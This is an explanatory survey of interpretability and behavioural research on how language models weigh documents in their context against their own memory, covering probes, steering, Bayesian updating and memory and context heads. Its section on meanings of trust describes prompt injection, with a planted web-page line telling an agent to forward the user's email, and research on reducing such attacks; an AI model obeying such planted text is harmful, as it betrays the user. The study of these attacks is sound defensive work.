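# How language models internally represent trust in the sources in their context

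## What would it mean for a model to represent trust in a source?

When a large language model answers a question, it can draw on what it learned in training and on the text in its context. The two usually agree, but researchers learn more from cases where they conflict. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example, in which the model receives a document containing the sentence "Paris is in England" and then the question "Where is Paris?" The model has to choose between the document's answer and France, the answer supported by its training, so something in its computation determines how much weight the document gets. It is an open question whether this is a quantity that researchers can find inside the network, measure and adjust, and whether "trust" is a fair name for it.

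A model's context is all the text it has when it answers, including instructions, messages, documents and the results of any tools it has called. Its memory, which the literature also calls parametric knowledge or the model's prior, is what training left in its weights, the billions of fixed numbers that define the network. A knowledge conflict occurs when context and memory support different answers, and a model that then gives the context's answer is context-following. These conflicts are routine because many products use retrieval, which means they search a document collection or the web for relevant passages and paste them into the context before the model answers. Retrieval can correct outdated memory, but it can also introduce misinformation where the model's memory was right.

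Inside the network, the text first becomes a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector it received, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

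h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. In the Paris case, attention has to carry "England" from the document to the last token, where the model chooses its next word, while "France" has to come from the weights. Minder and colleagues reason that a model able to give either answer on request must at least extract an answer from memory, extract one from the context, and choose which to give. A representation of trust, if there is one, would be part of that choice, separate from the representations of "France" and "England".

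### Four meanings of trust

"Trust" can refer to at least four things a model might do, and writers do not always say which they mean.

The Paris case concerns how much a model relies on context over memory. The right amount of reliance varies even within one conversation. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece, asks for its main argument, and then asks what critics would say. The model should stay close to the text for the first question and draw on memory for the second, though the document is the same and nothing about its author has to change.

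A model can rate one source as more credible than another even when neither conflicts with its memory. Suppose two documents disagree about a shop's opening hours, and the model has no memory of them. If it prefers the shop's own website to an old forum post, it is ranking the sources. A model can also appear to rank sources when it is responding to something else. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) studied AI agents that carry notes from earlier work into later decisions, and found that the agents acted on how confidently a note was phrased. Where the note came from made little difference. Claims had the same effect with an attribution, without one, or with a forged authoritative one. A "credibility" signal found in such an agent may well be a signal for confident prose.

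Trusting a text can also mean letting it give instructions. A web page can be accurate and still contain a line telling any AI agent that reads it to forward the user's email. An agent should believe the page's factual content without following that instruction. Security researchers call the planted line a prompt injection. The usual defense depends on role, meaning the labeled part of the context that a text belongs to (system instructions, user message, tool output) and the authority that goes with it. In principle, role can also affect what a model believes. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) examines whether a model adopts a false claim more readily when the claim arrives as the output of a tool. The worry is that an agent will write an unchecked guess into its memory store and a later session will read it back as an established record, with no new evidence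 behind it. The paper also cautions that if a model responds differently to two complete message packages, that alone does not show that the channel has authority of its own.

The last meaning is reliance on a user's unverifiable claim. Someone writes that she is a nurse, or that she has already backed up the disk. The model's weights contain no information about her, so there is no knowledge conflict, and there is no second source to compare. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of trust from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. An assistant is vulnerable in this sense when its answer would go wrong if the user's claim were false. The team built 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies. Both replies complete the user's request, but only one depends on the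 claim, so distrust here does not mean refusal.

These four behaviors need not share one representation, since a model can accept a page's facts but ignore its instructions, or follow a document over its memory without ranking that document against other sources. The little direct evidence available suggests a partial overlap. Lasnier and colleagues learned a set of vectors, one per layer, that made models rely more or less on users' claims when added to the residual stream. When they applied the trust-lowering vectors to both user messages and tool outputs, prompt injections succeeded less often. When they applied them to user messages alone, the agent distrusted the user but still treated tool outputs as before, and injections succeeded as often as they did without the vectors.

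These results tentatively suggest that relying on a user's claim and obeying a planted instruction have something in common inside these models, since the vectors carried over. They also tentatively suggest that the level of trust attaches to particular stretches of text rather than to the whole context. The common element in the two behaviors could still be something broader than trust, such as general wariness. The team found that its vectors were nearly at right angles to known directions for refusal and for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), which makes those two explanations less likely, but it leaves finer separation to future work.

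### What a linear representation is

Most work on these questions looks for a direction in the model's activations. An activation here is the residual stream at one token after one layer, which is a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector of length one in the same space, and the activation's coordinate is how far it lies along that direction. One activation has coordinates along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose vector might lie far along directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

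The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. If this is true of a concept, the activation's coordinate along its direction should measure how strongly the concept is present, and moving the activation along that direction should change the model's behavior to match. The hypothesis has a strong version, which applies to every concept a network uses, and a weak version, which applies only to some.

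In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. No single counterexample can refute the weak version, which claims only that some concepts are represented linearly, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept is not one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is testable only when it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature, and the data. By that standard, the claim "language models have a trust direction" is not testable, because it specifies none of these.

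A small network trained on records of Othello games illustrates why the choice of feature matters. Researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, to identify the pieces on the board. The probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate when the property was whether a square held a black or a white piece, but a linear probe reached 99 percent when it was "my piece" against "your piece". The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not tried at first. Similarly, a probe for "credible" against "not credible" might find nothing in a model whose activations separate, say, "fits what I was told earlier" from "does not".

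The survey reports that researchers have found a good linear form for some relations that models know well, such as which city is a country's capital, but not for others, such as which person runs which company. The difference seems to depend on how often the related words occur together in the training text. A failure to find a direction therefore does not show that the model lacks the information. The survey also notes that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, although the existing theory covers only the last layer, and nobody has a settled explanation for the mismatch.

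### Finding a direction

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi et al., 2025) divides this kind of work into reading, which locates a representation, and control, which changes it. There are several ways to read a representation.

The simplest is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on many prompts in which a claim comes from a reference work, and on matching prompts in which the same claim comes from an anonymous post. She records the activation at the same layer and token each time, averages each group and subtracts:

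v = mean(h, reference work) − mean(h, anonymous post).

The method takes minutes and needs no training. But v includes everything that differs between the two groups, so if the reference-work prompts are longer or more formal, v will include length and formality too.

A linear probe does the same job by learning a weight for each entry of the activation, so that the weighted sum predicts a label such as "credible source". The list of weights is itself a direction. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given input. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a feature is active and guess what it stands for. The dictionary may include a feature nobody thought to look for, but it may also lack one that matches the concept under study.

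Researchers can also skip labels for the concept and search directly for a direction that changes the model's output, as Lasnier and colleagues did. Such a direction alters behavior by construction, so seeing it do so on similar prompts tells us rather little about what it represents. They trained one set of vectors to act on user messages and another to act on the assistant's own words as it wrote them. The two sets had much the same effect on behavior but pointed in quite different directions. Since more than one direction can change the same behavior, a direction's success in changing it does not prove that it is *the* trust direction.

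A probe can score well by learning a shortcut. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example from grammar, in which a probe that labels "walk" as a verb may have learned only that the word "walk" goes with the label "verb", and nothing about the word's place in the sentence. Similarly, if every claim from one newspaper is labeled "credible" in the training set, a credibility probe could get a high score just by recognizing the newspaper's name.

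*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check, called a control task. For grammar, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trains a fresh probe of the same kind to predict these labels. The probe can learn them only by memorizing which label belongs to each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, a high score on the real task may reflect the probe's capacity to memorize. For publishers, the equivalent is to assign each name a random credibility label and test whether a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones.

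The choice of control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when copied into another run. Earlier states recover answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state comes. To test for this, one control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, so position alone cannot explain their scores. The average margins were 0.28 and 0.26 in the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

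It also helps to keep the probe simple, because a flexible enough probe can assemble the answer itself from partial information. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a sufficiently complex mapping matched even a randomly initialized network to whatever causal model the investigators chose.

### Changing one coordinate

A small numerical example illustrates control. Suppose an activation has three entries, h = (2, 1, −1), and the candidate direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The coordinate of h along u is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.0.

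Suppose further that high values of this coordinate go with answering from the document. To set it to −2, take out the part of h that lies along u, which is 2.0 × u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). That leaves (0.8, −0.6, −1). Then put back −2 × u = (−1.2, −1.6, 0). The result is (−0.4, −2.2, −1). The third entry has not moved, because u has no component there, and everything at right angles to u is as it was. In general the edit is

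h′ = h − (h · u)u + cu,

where c is the new coordinate and h · u is the old one.

Researchers also use several related edits. The table shows each one applied to the same activation. If an edit copies from a second run of the model, that run's activation is (1, −2, 3), with coordinate −1.

| Edit | New activation | New coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Add −4u | (−0.4, −2.2, −1) | −2 |
| Set the coordinate to −2 | (−0.4, −2.2, −1) | −2 |
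| Remove the coordinate | (0.8, −0.6, −1) | 0 |
| Exchange the coordinate with the second run | (0.2, −1.4, −1) | −1 |
| Patch in the whole activation from the second run | (1, −2, 3) | −1 |

Adding a vector and setting a coordinate are both forms of steering, and they give the same result here only because of the starting value. Adding −4u to the second run's activation would move its coordinate from −1 to −5, whereas setting the coordinate would make it −2, as it would for any input. Adding shifts every input by the same amount and so preserves the differences among them, while setting removes those differences. This matters for a model that should trust some documents more than others.

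Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. If the two prompts differ only in that one includes "ignore the context" and the other "only listen to the context", a patch that flips the answer shows that the copied activation carries the instruction, or something computed from it. But the patch also copies everything else in the activation. Coordinate exchange is narrower because it swaps only the part along u. Its advantage over steering is that the model produced the new value on a real prompt, whereas in steering the experimenter chooses it. Minder and colleagues used exchange to learn their direction, a one-dimensional "knob" between context and memory.

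### From readable to used

A researcher who calls a direction in a model's activations "trust" can make three claims about it, each stronger than the last. The first is that trust is decodable, meaning that the coordinate along that direction predicts some property of the source or of the model's answer. The second is that the direction gives control, meaning that changing the coordinate changes the answer. The third is that the direction is in use, meaning that the model itself relies on it when nobody intervenes. Lee and colleagues mainly distinguish the *formation* of a representation from its *use*, and they complain that the literature often confuses the two. Control is also worth separating from use, since an experimenter can often change a network's output through a direction that the network does not ordinarily rely on.

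Some philosophers would not call information a representation merely because it can be decoded. According to *Use and usability* (2026), information that sits in one part of a system and never reaches the parts that produce behavior may not qualify. Harding's 2023 proposal, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires that the system use the information and that the representation be capable of error. The second requirement is disputed, and *Representation in large language models* rejects it as a test. It still seems a natural requirement for trust, since a coordinate that tracked credibility ought to be too high for a convincing forgery.

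Information that a probe can decode from a model may have little effect on the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, on prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. It used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked them by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to a small change in them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting 16 features common to both rankings changed 13 percent of answers, and deleting 54 changed 27 percent. Deleting equally small sets that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and deleting random sets changed 1 percent. On held-out statements the difference was smaller, at 12 percent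 for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but most of what the probe relied on mattered little to the answer.

Deleting the 16 shared features in that experiment changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". It did not make the model more honest or more accurate. The features did control the output, but it would be wrong to call this control of honesty. A supposed trust direction could be mislabeled in the same way if, for instance, it made the model say "no" more often whatever the source.

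A weak probe result is not a reason to skip an intervention such as patching. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image-recognition networks that count objects and found that patching the middle layers changed the network's answer, although probes recovered little there. It also found places in the final layer where a probe could read the count easily but patching had no effect.

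Steering can show that a coordinate controls a model's output, but usually not that the model ordinarily uses it. A large enough push can take an activation to values that never occur in ordinary runs, and Barez and colleagues point out that an intervention may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. To show that a coordinate is in use, a researcher has to start from variation that occurs without intervention. In the Paris case, she might attribute the sentence about England to an encyclopedia in one prompt and to an anonymous post in another. If the model answers "England" more often in the encyclopedia version, the difference in rates is an authority gap. She then checks whether the coordinate differs between the two versions, and whether changing only the anonymous version's coordinate to match the encyclopedia's makes "England" more common. In the strongest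 test, she holds the coordinate fixed while changing the attribution and measures how much of the gap disappears. She also exchanges values along random directions to measure how much of any effect comes from disturbing the network at all.

A null result is harder to interpret. Networks often carry the same information along several routes, so a model may show the full authority gap after the edit because another route still carries the information. Barez and colleagues argue that in deletion experiments generally, unchanged behavior does not establish that the model did not use what the researcher removed.

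## When do models believe a document over their own memory?

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would combine a memory with someone else's word. Suppose a colleague answers a certain kind of question correctly 90 percent of the time, and when she is wrong she is equally likely to give any of nine wrong answers. If the right answer is X, she says X with probability 0.9. If the right answer is something else, she says X with probability 0.1/9, or about 0.011. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on X by the ratio of these two numbers:

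odds after = odds before × 0.9 / (0.1/9) = odds before × 81.

Whether a listener should believe her depends on the starting odds. If the listener's memory puts the odds on X at 0.001, her word raises them to 0.081, a probability of about 7.5 percent. If the odds start at 0.1, her word raises them to 8.1, a probability of about 89 percent. The listener trusts her equally in both cases but should accept her answer only in the second. Trust in the source and confidence in memory are therefore separate inputs. A model may stick to its own answer because it distrusts the document or because it is confident in its memory, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

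More generally, a source that is right with probability r, and spreads its errors evenly over m wrong answers, multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by mr/(1 − r). If the colleague's errors were always the same popular misconception, hearing it from her would multiply its odds by only 9. If someone would say X whether or not it was true, the factor is 1, so hearing them say it doesn't change the odds of X.

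Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared three small open models with this benchmark. They added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option exam questions, sometimes replacing the professor with a friend or a dog, and sampled each prompt hundreds of times to estimate the probability of each answer. On average, the hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about the same amount for any starting probability between 10 and 90 percent. The ratios between the probabilities of the other three answers barely changed. Bayes' rule predicts both patterns, since multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm.

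The professor's hints produced a larger shift than the friend's, but the friend's and the dog's had nearly the same effect. A source that is right 25 percent of the time on four-option questions is guessing and should have no effect. Yet in the two models that Guo and colleagues tested for this, hints from such a source still raised the odds of the hinted answer considerably, as did hints from a source with a declared accuracy of zero. The shift also varied from question to question, and the dog tended to be persuasive on the same questions as the friend. A Bayesian with a fixed opinion of each source would not show this variation.

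Larger models may follow Bayes' theorem more closely when they update their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that the correlation between models' updates and those the theorem implies rose with model size and with benchmark performance across five model families. But Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

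### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Most of the evidence is cruder than this, and comes from counting how often a model gives the document's answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) lists the three types of knowledge conflict that researchers usually distinguish. The Paris case is a context-memory conflict. In an inter-context conflict, two passages contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it answers differently when someone rephrases the question.

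Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced a simple way to create context-memory conflicts. They took passages from which a model had answered correctly and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, for example, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 rather than on Germany. They then computed the memorization ratio, o/(o + s), where o is how often the model gives the original answer and s is how often it gives the substitute.

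Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarizes the earlier result as models keeping the memorized answer about 47 percent of the time. I would not put much weight on any single number, because the ratio varied greatly.

One model fine-tuned on search questions answered from memory instead of the document 29.5 percent of the time on questions from its training set, and 1.5 percent of the time on questions whose answers never appeared in that set. On familiar questions, the rate rose from under 15 percent in the smallest model to 50 percent or more in the largest. Models trained with less relevant passages also relied more on memory, even when the test passage was good. They seem to have learned during training how much to trust a document.

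In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that changing a passage by swapping one name for another made it too easy for models to reject. For example, a passage that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument is incoherent. They first had each model answer from memory, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer, and kept only questions on which the model's own answer was stable. Models that had kept their own answers when shown swapped names now mostly switched to the passage's answer. When given two fluent passages contradicting its answer to a question about people, films or places, ChatGPT chose the passages' answer about 96 percent of the time, GPT-4 about 91 percent and Google's PaLM2 about 84 percent.

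But more than fluency changed. The passage claiming that the capital of France is Néma also cites the French government's official website and describes a royal palace in Néma. This extra detail or the appeal to authority may explain some of the effect.

When Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting their remembered answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT kept its own answer 43 percent of the time and GPT-4 65 percent. The researchers call this return to memory confirmation bias, but Bayesian reasoning would lead to the same behavior. Two equally reliable sources that disagree cancel out and leave the prior, so a model that is confident in its memory should nearly always keep its answer. By that standard, ChatGPT's 43 percent is too low. The effect of passage order is harder to justify. PaLM2 kept its answer 39 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72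 percent when it came second.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) replaced the answer in every retrieved passage and found that models relied less on memory as the number of passages grew. Relying less on memory is reasonable if the added passages are independent, since two independent colleagues like the one above would multiply the odds by 81 × 81 = 6,561, but not if they are copies. Yet when Fouilhé and colleagues repeated a false sentence word for word, a single extra copy brought context-following to between 85 and 97 percent in every size of Pythia, a family of open research models.

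### Measuring persuasion

A count of answers misses any change in confidence that stops short of changing the answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores that use the whole distribution of answers. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

where the sum runs over all answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with the context and without it, and it is zero if the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

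χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q).

Suppose a model assigns 90 percent probability to France and 10 percent to England, then 20 percent to France and 80 percent to England after reading the document. The persuasion score is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 with natural logarithms. The document raised the odds on England from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36. If the model had started at 50 percent each and the document had raised the odds by the same factor, the score would have been 0.57. The score therefore depends on the model's confidence in its memory as well as its trust in the document, and only the factor of 36 corresponds to trust in the Bayesian sense.

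Du and colleagues applied the scores to Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, half about real entities and half about invented ones.

Contexts were more persuasive when they mentioned the entity in question, and on yes–no questions, a sentence was more persuasive when it began with "Definitely". In the model studied most closely, context had less influence on answers about entities that were common in the training data, as one would expect if familiarity makes a model more confident in its memory.

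The persuasion score also doesn't show which way a document moves the model's answers, so a document that makes the model more confident in the answer "France" still scores above zero. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposed a targeted version that measures how far a context moves the answers toward a chosen answer.

### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that findings that models stick to their memory and findings that they accept the document conflict only because they come from different situations. If a model sees one document and nothing prompts it to recall what it knows, the quality of the document should matter most. If the context contains both the document and the model's own answer, the model's confidence in its memory should matter most. If the instructions specify which source to use, they should override everything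 else.

The study used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, split into three equal groups by how many Wikipedia page views their subjects receive. Five models answered each question first with no document, then with a single false sentence, and then with the false sentence shown after they had committed to an answer. In the main version of this commitment test, the model's earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation, and the user then presented the false sentence. In a further test on 100 questions, the models were told either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

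| Model | Sentence alone | After commitment | After commitment, obscure facts | After commitment, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

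When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. Gemini deferred to the document almost regardless of commitment or popularity, but resisted it well when told to. Its deference therefore seems to be a default rather than an inability to recall the answer.

The 99.1 percent figure is surprising by the Bayesian standard. If Claude was 99 percent sure of a film's director, a contrary sentence should have changed its answer only if the source was more than about 92 percent accurate, assuming nine equally likely errors. Here the sentence had no source. But the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly without a document, so they often had little knowledge to override. A statement followed by a question about it also looks like a reading exercise, and if the models treated it as one, their following the sentence is weak evidence that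 they believed it.

The effect of commitment is uncertain for a similar reason. The prompt in that test also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which might make a model more careful even if it hadn't committed to an answer. When the prompt only restated the model's answer within a single message, GPT-5.5 stayed at 98.2 percent and Claude at 94.2 percent.

The three regimes are a sensible way to sort experiments, but one study with one-sentence contexts does not establish that they are three different processes. Coherence plausibly explains the disagreement between Longpre and Xie, but the best evidence for this is Xie and colleagues' own comparison of the two kinds of passage on the same models. Jeripity Venkata never varied coherence, and acknowledges this. Both sides of the supposed contradiction between single and multiple documents come from Xie and colleagues' paper, which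 is cited under another name for one side. The reversal by instructions is the best-supported part of the framework, although DeepSeek followed the false sentence less often after commitment than when told to ignore it, and gave neither answer in a quarter of the commitment cases.

### Longer documents

Fouilhé and colleagues tested coherence more directly on 31 open models. Replacing a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the document's answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. This supports Xie and colleagues, but adding unrelated text also changed how often models followed the context. In one Pythia model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate from 29 to 93 percent. The same paragraph lowered it in many models from other families.

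The wording of the prompt made an even larger difference. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, never gave the memorized capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. The popularity effect was also less general than the three-regime study suggests. It appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in the largest. All of these tests used raw text completion, so the results may not apply to chat products.

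Lai and Huang (2026) ran the closest thing to a realistic replication in *FutureBench*. They gave six models news-style passages for 3,629 questions about dated events. For each question, they had Gemini 3 Flash write a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. They also asked every model the question without a passage, to see which facts it knew. In the standard prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer it believed correct.

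On events from before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 33.1 percent of the facts it knew and 76.4 percent of those it did not. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 74.1 and 94.0 percent. All five models tested on these events adopted the false answer more often for facts they did not know, so confidence in memory matters even with a single document and no prior commitment. This counts against the three-regime account, unless the prompt's mention of the model's own knowledge is enough to engage its memory. If an experiment can be reclassified this easily, the account is hard to test.

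Lai and Huang found that asking a model to check a passage can make it more likely to adopt the passage's false answers. One prompt told models to verify the passage but to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. On the earlier events, this prompt raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 42.7 to 74.8 percent and cut its accuracy on true passages from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, mostly because the model declined to answer. Another prompt warned that passages might be misleading and told models to prioritize their own knowledge. It lowered adoption of false answers in all five models and changed accuracy on true passages by less than one percentage point.

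These passages are longer than one sentence, but a model wrote them and they name no source, so they don't show whether a publisher's name or a claim's stated authority matters. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) varies stated authority directly.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, point to a limit of all such experiments. If a retrieved passage claims that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the model answers "no", it may have noticed the conflict and rejected the claim, or it may have ignored the passage. They tried to make the choice visible by asking models to write out the document's answer and their own, identify the disputed premise, and then decide. On altered passages, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0 to 78.1 percent and that of three Claude models by 2 to 5 points. When they corrupted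 the written reasoning, only Gemini's answers proved highly sensitive to it, so the Claude models apparently depended less on the reasoning they wrote down.

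## Which parts of the network carry the document's answer and which carry memory's?

When a document says "England" but the model answers "France" from memory, the model may have outweighed the document's answer or never used it. Researchers tell these cases apart by tracking both answers through the layers, usually with the logit lens. In its last step, a model multiplies the final residual stream by a weight matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies the same step partway through the network, or to the output of a single component, to show how far that vector favors "France" or "England". It is less reliable in the early layers, where a vector may hold information in a form that the last step can't decode.

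Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token in 31 models and found that the document's answer and memory's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

### How each answer reaches the last token

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, draws answers from the prompt and from memory. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They first set the outputs of some blocks to zero and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Zeroing feed-forward blocks had a large effect in the early layers and almost none in the late ones. At the last token, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers mattered most. These results are consistent with early feed-forward blocks adding facts about France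 to the vector for "France" and later attention heads carrying an answer forward.

They then blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The results suggest that the last token first receives the relation ("capital of"), then the country, and only then the candidate answers. "Rome" comes from the word "Rome" in the document, while "Paris" comes from the mentions of France, including the document's own. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, but blocking attention to the document's "France" made it less probable. A false sentence about France therefore also gives the model another mention of France from which to recall "Paris".

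A model can give the answer it remembers by copying it from the context. When the prompt contained one sentence supporting Paris and one supporting Rome, GPT-2 XL chose Paris 97.6 percent of the time, but it copied "Paris" from the text instead of recalling it from "France". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that recall itself relies on several separate mechanisms that add up to the right answer, and that none of them is enough alone.

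The heads that copy from the context seem to find what to copy by matching words. *HeadMem* (2026) found that such heads in Llama and Mistral models attend to whatever comes right after the question's tokens in the context. Masking 16 of these heads lowered a Llama model's score on a long-document retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4. The heads also miss evidence that shares no token with the question. This matching depends on how a text is worded, regardless of who wrote it.

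### Scoring heads and switching them off

The simplest way to score a head is to apply the logit lens to its output. If a head adds 0.4 to the logit of the document's answer, "Rome", and 1.6 to the logit of memory's answer, "Paris", the difference of −1.2 counts as support for memory. This score leaves out the head's effect on later layers. To test whether a head matters, researchers multiply its output by a factor while the model runs. A factor above 1 strengthens the head, 0 switches it off, and a negative factor reverses its output.

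Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, scored all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4b on questions about capitals. They chose one "memory head" in layer 15 and multiplied its output by −0.7. Across about 63,000 prompts, the share of answers giving the document's city rose from 26 to 86.2 percent, and the share giving the real capital fell from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the head had less effect, raising the share of real capitals only to 50 percent. The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, so it probably helps recall places rather than weigh memory against text in general. On CounterFact, a collection of facts from many domains, the same intervention made both kinds of answer less common.

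Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed 96 percent of them with the false answer. Two heads in its late layers favored the true answer, mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit rather than by raising the logit of "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to the false answer by 5 changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values, and raised the share of true answers from 4 to about 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three values raised the share from 30 to about 50 percent.

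Jin and colleagues scored heads by how sensitive each answer was to them. They called the top 5 percent for memory's answer memory heads and the top 5 percent for the document's answer context heads, which in GPT-2 XL means 60 of its 1,200 heads for each group. But a sensitivity score mixes a head's own effect with those of other heads, so for their pruning method, PH3, they used a more careful procedure called path patching:

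1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run it again with the document's answer replaced by a token for "unknown".
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head frozen at its recorded output, except for one head, which gets its output from the second run.

The score measures how much this swap shrinks the lead of the document's answer over memory's. To make a model rely on either memory or the document, PH3 prunes the heads that work against that source's answer by setting them to zero. Averaged over eight models on the capitals task, pruning raised the use of memory from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, or the use of the document from 50.3 to 88.8 percent, depending on which heads were removed. Instructions in the prompt were much less dependable. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory cut its use of memory from 59.2 to 12.5 percent.

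The heads that Jin and colleagues found using questions about capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents. In LLaMA2-7B, pruning context heads raised the use of memory on official languages from 18.8 to 73.7 percent. They concluded that memory heads and context heads are universal, but these relations are all close to geography. They left open what pruning does to a model's other abilities.

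### Facts or copies?

A head that suppresses a false answer might do so because the answer is false, or it might suppress anything the model is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting the true answer into the document. If a head suppresses only falsehoods, strengthening it should not make the true answer less likely. But when they multiplied the relevant attention values by 10, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B each gave the true answer less than 70 percent of the time, even though the prompt had just stated it. The heads that Ortu and colleagues had linked to factual recall therefore seem to suppress copying in general.

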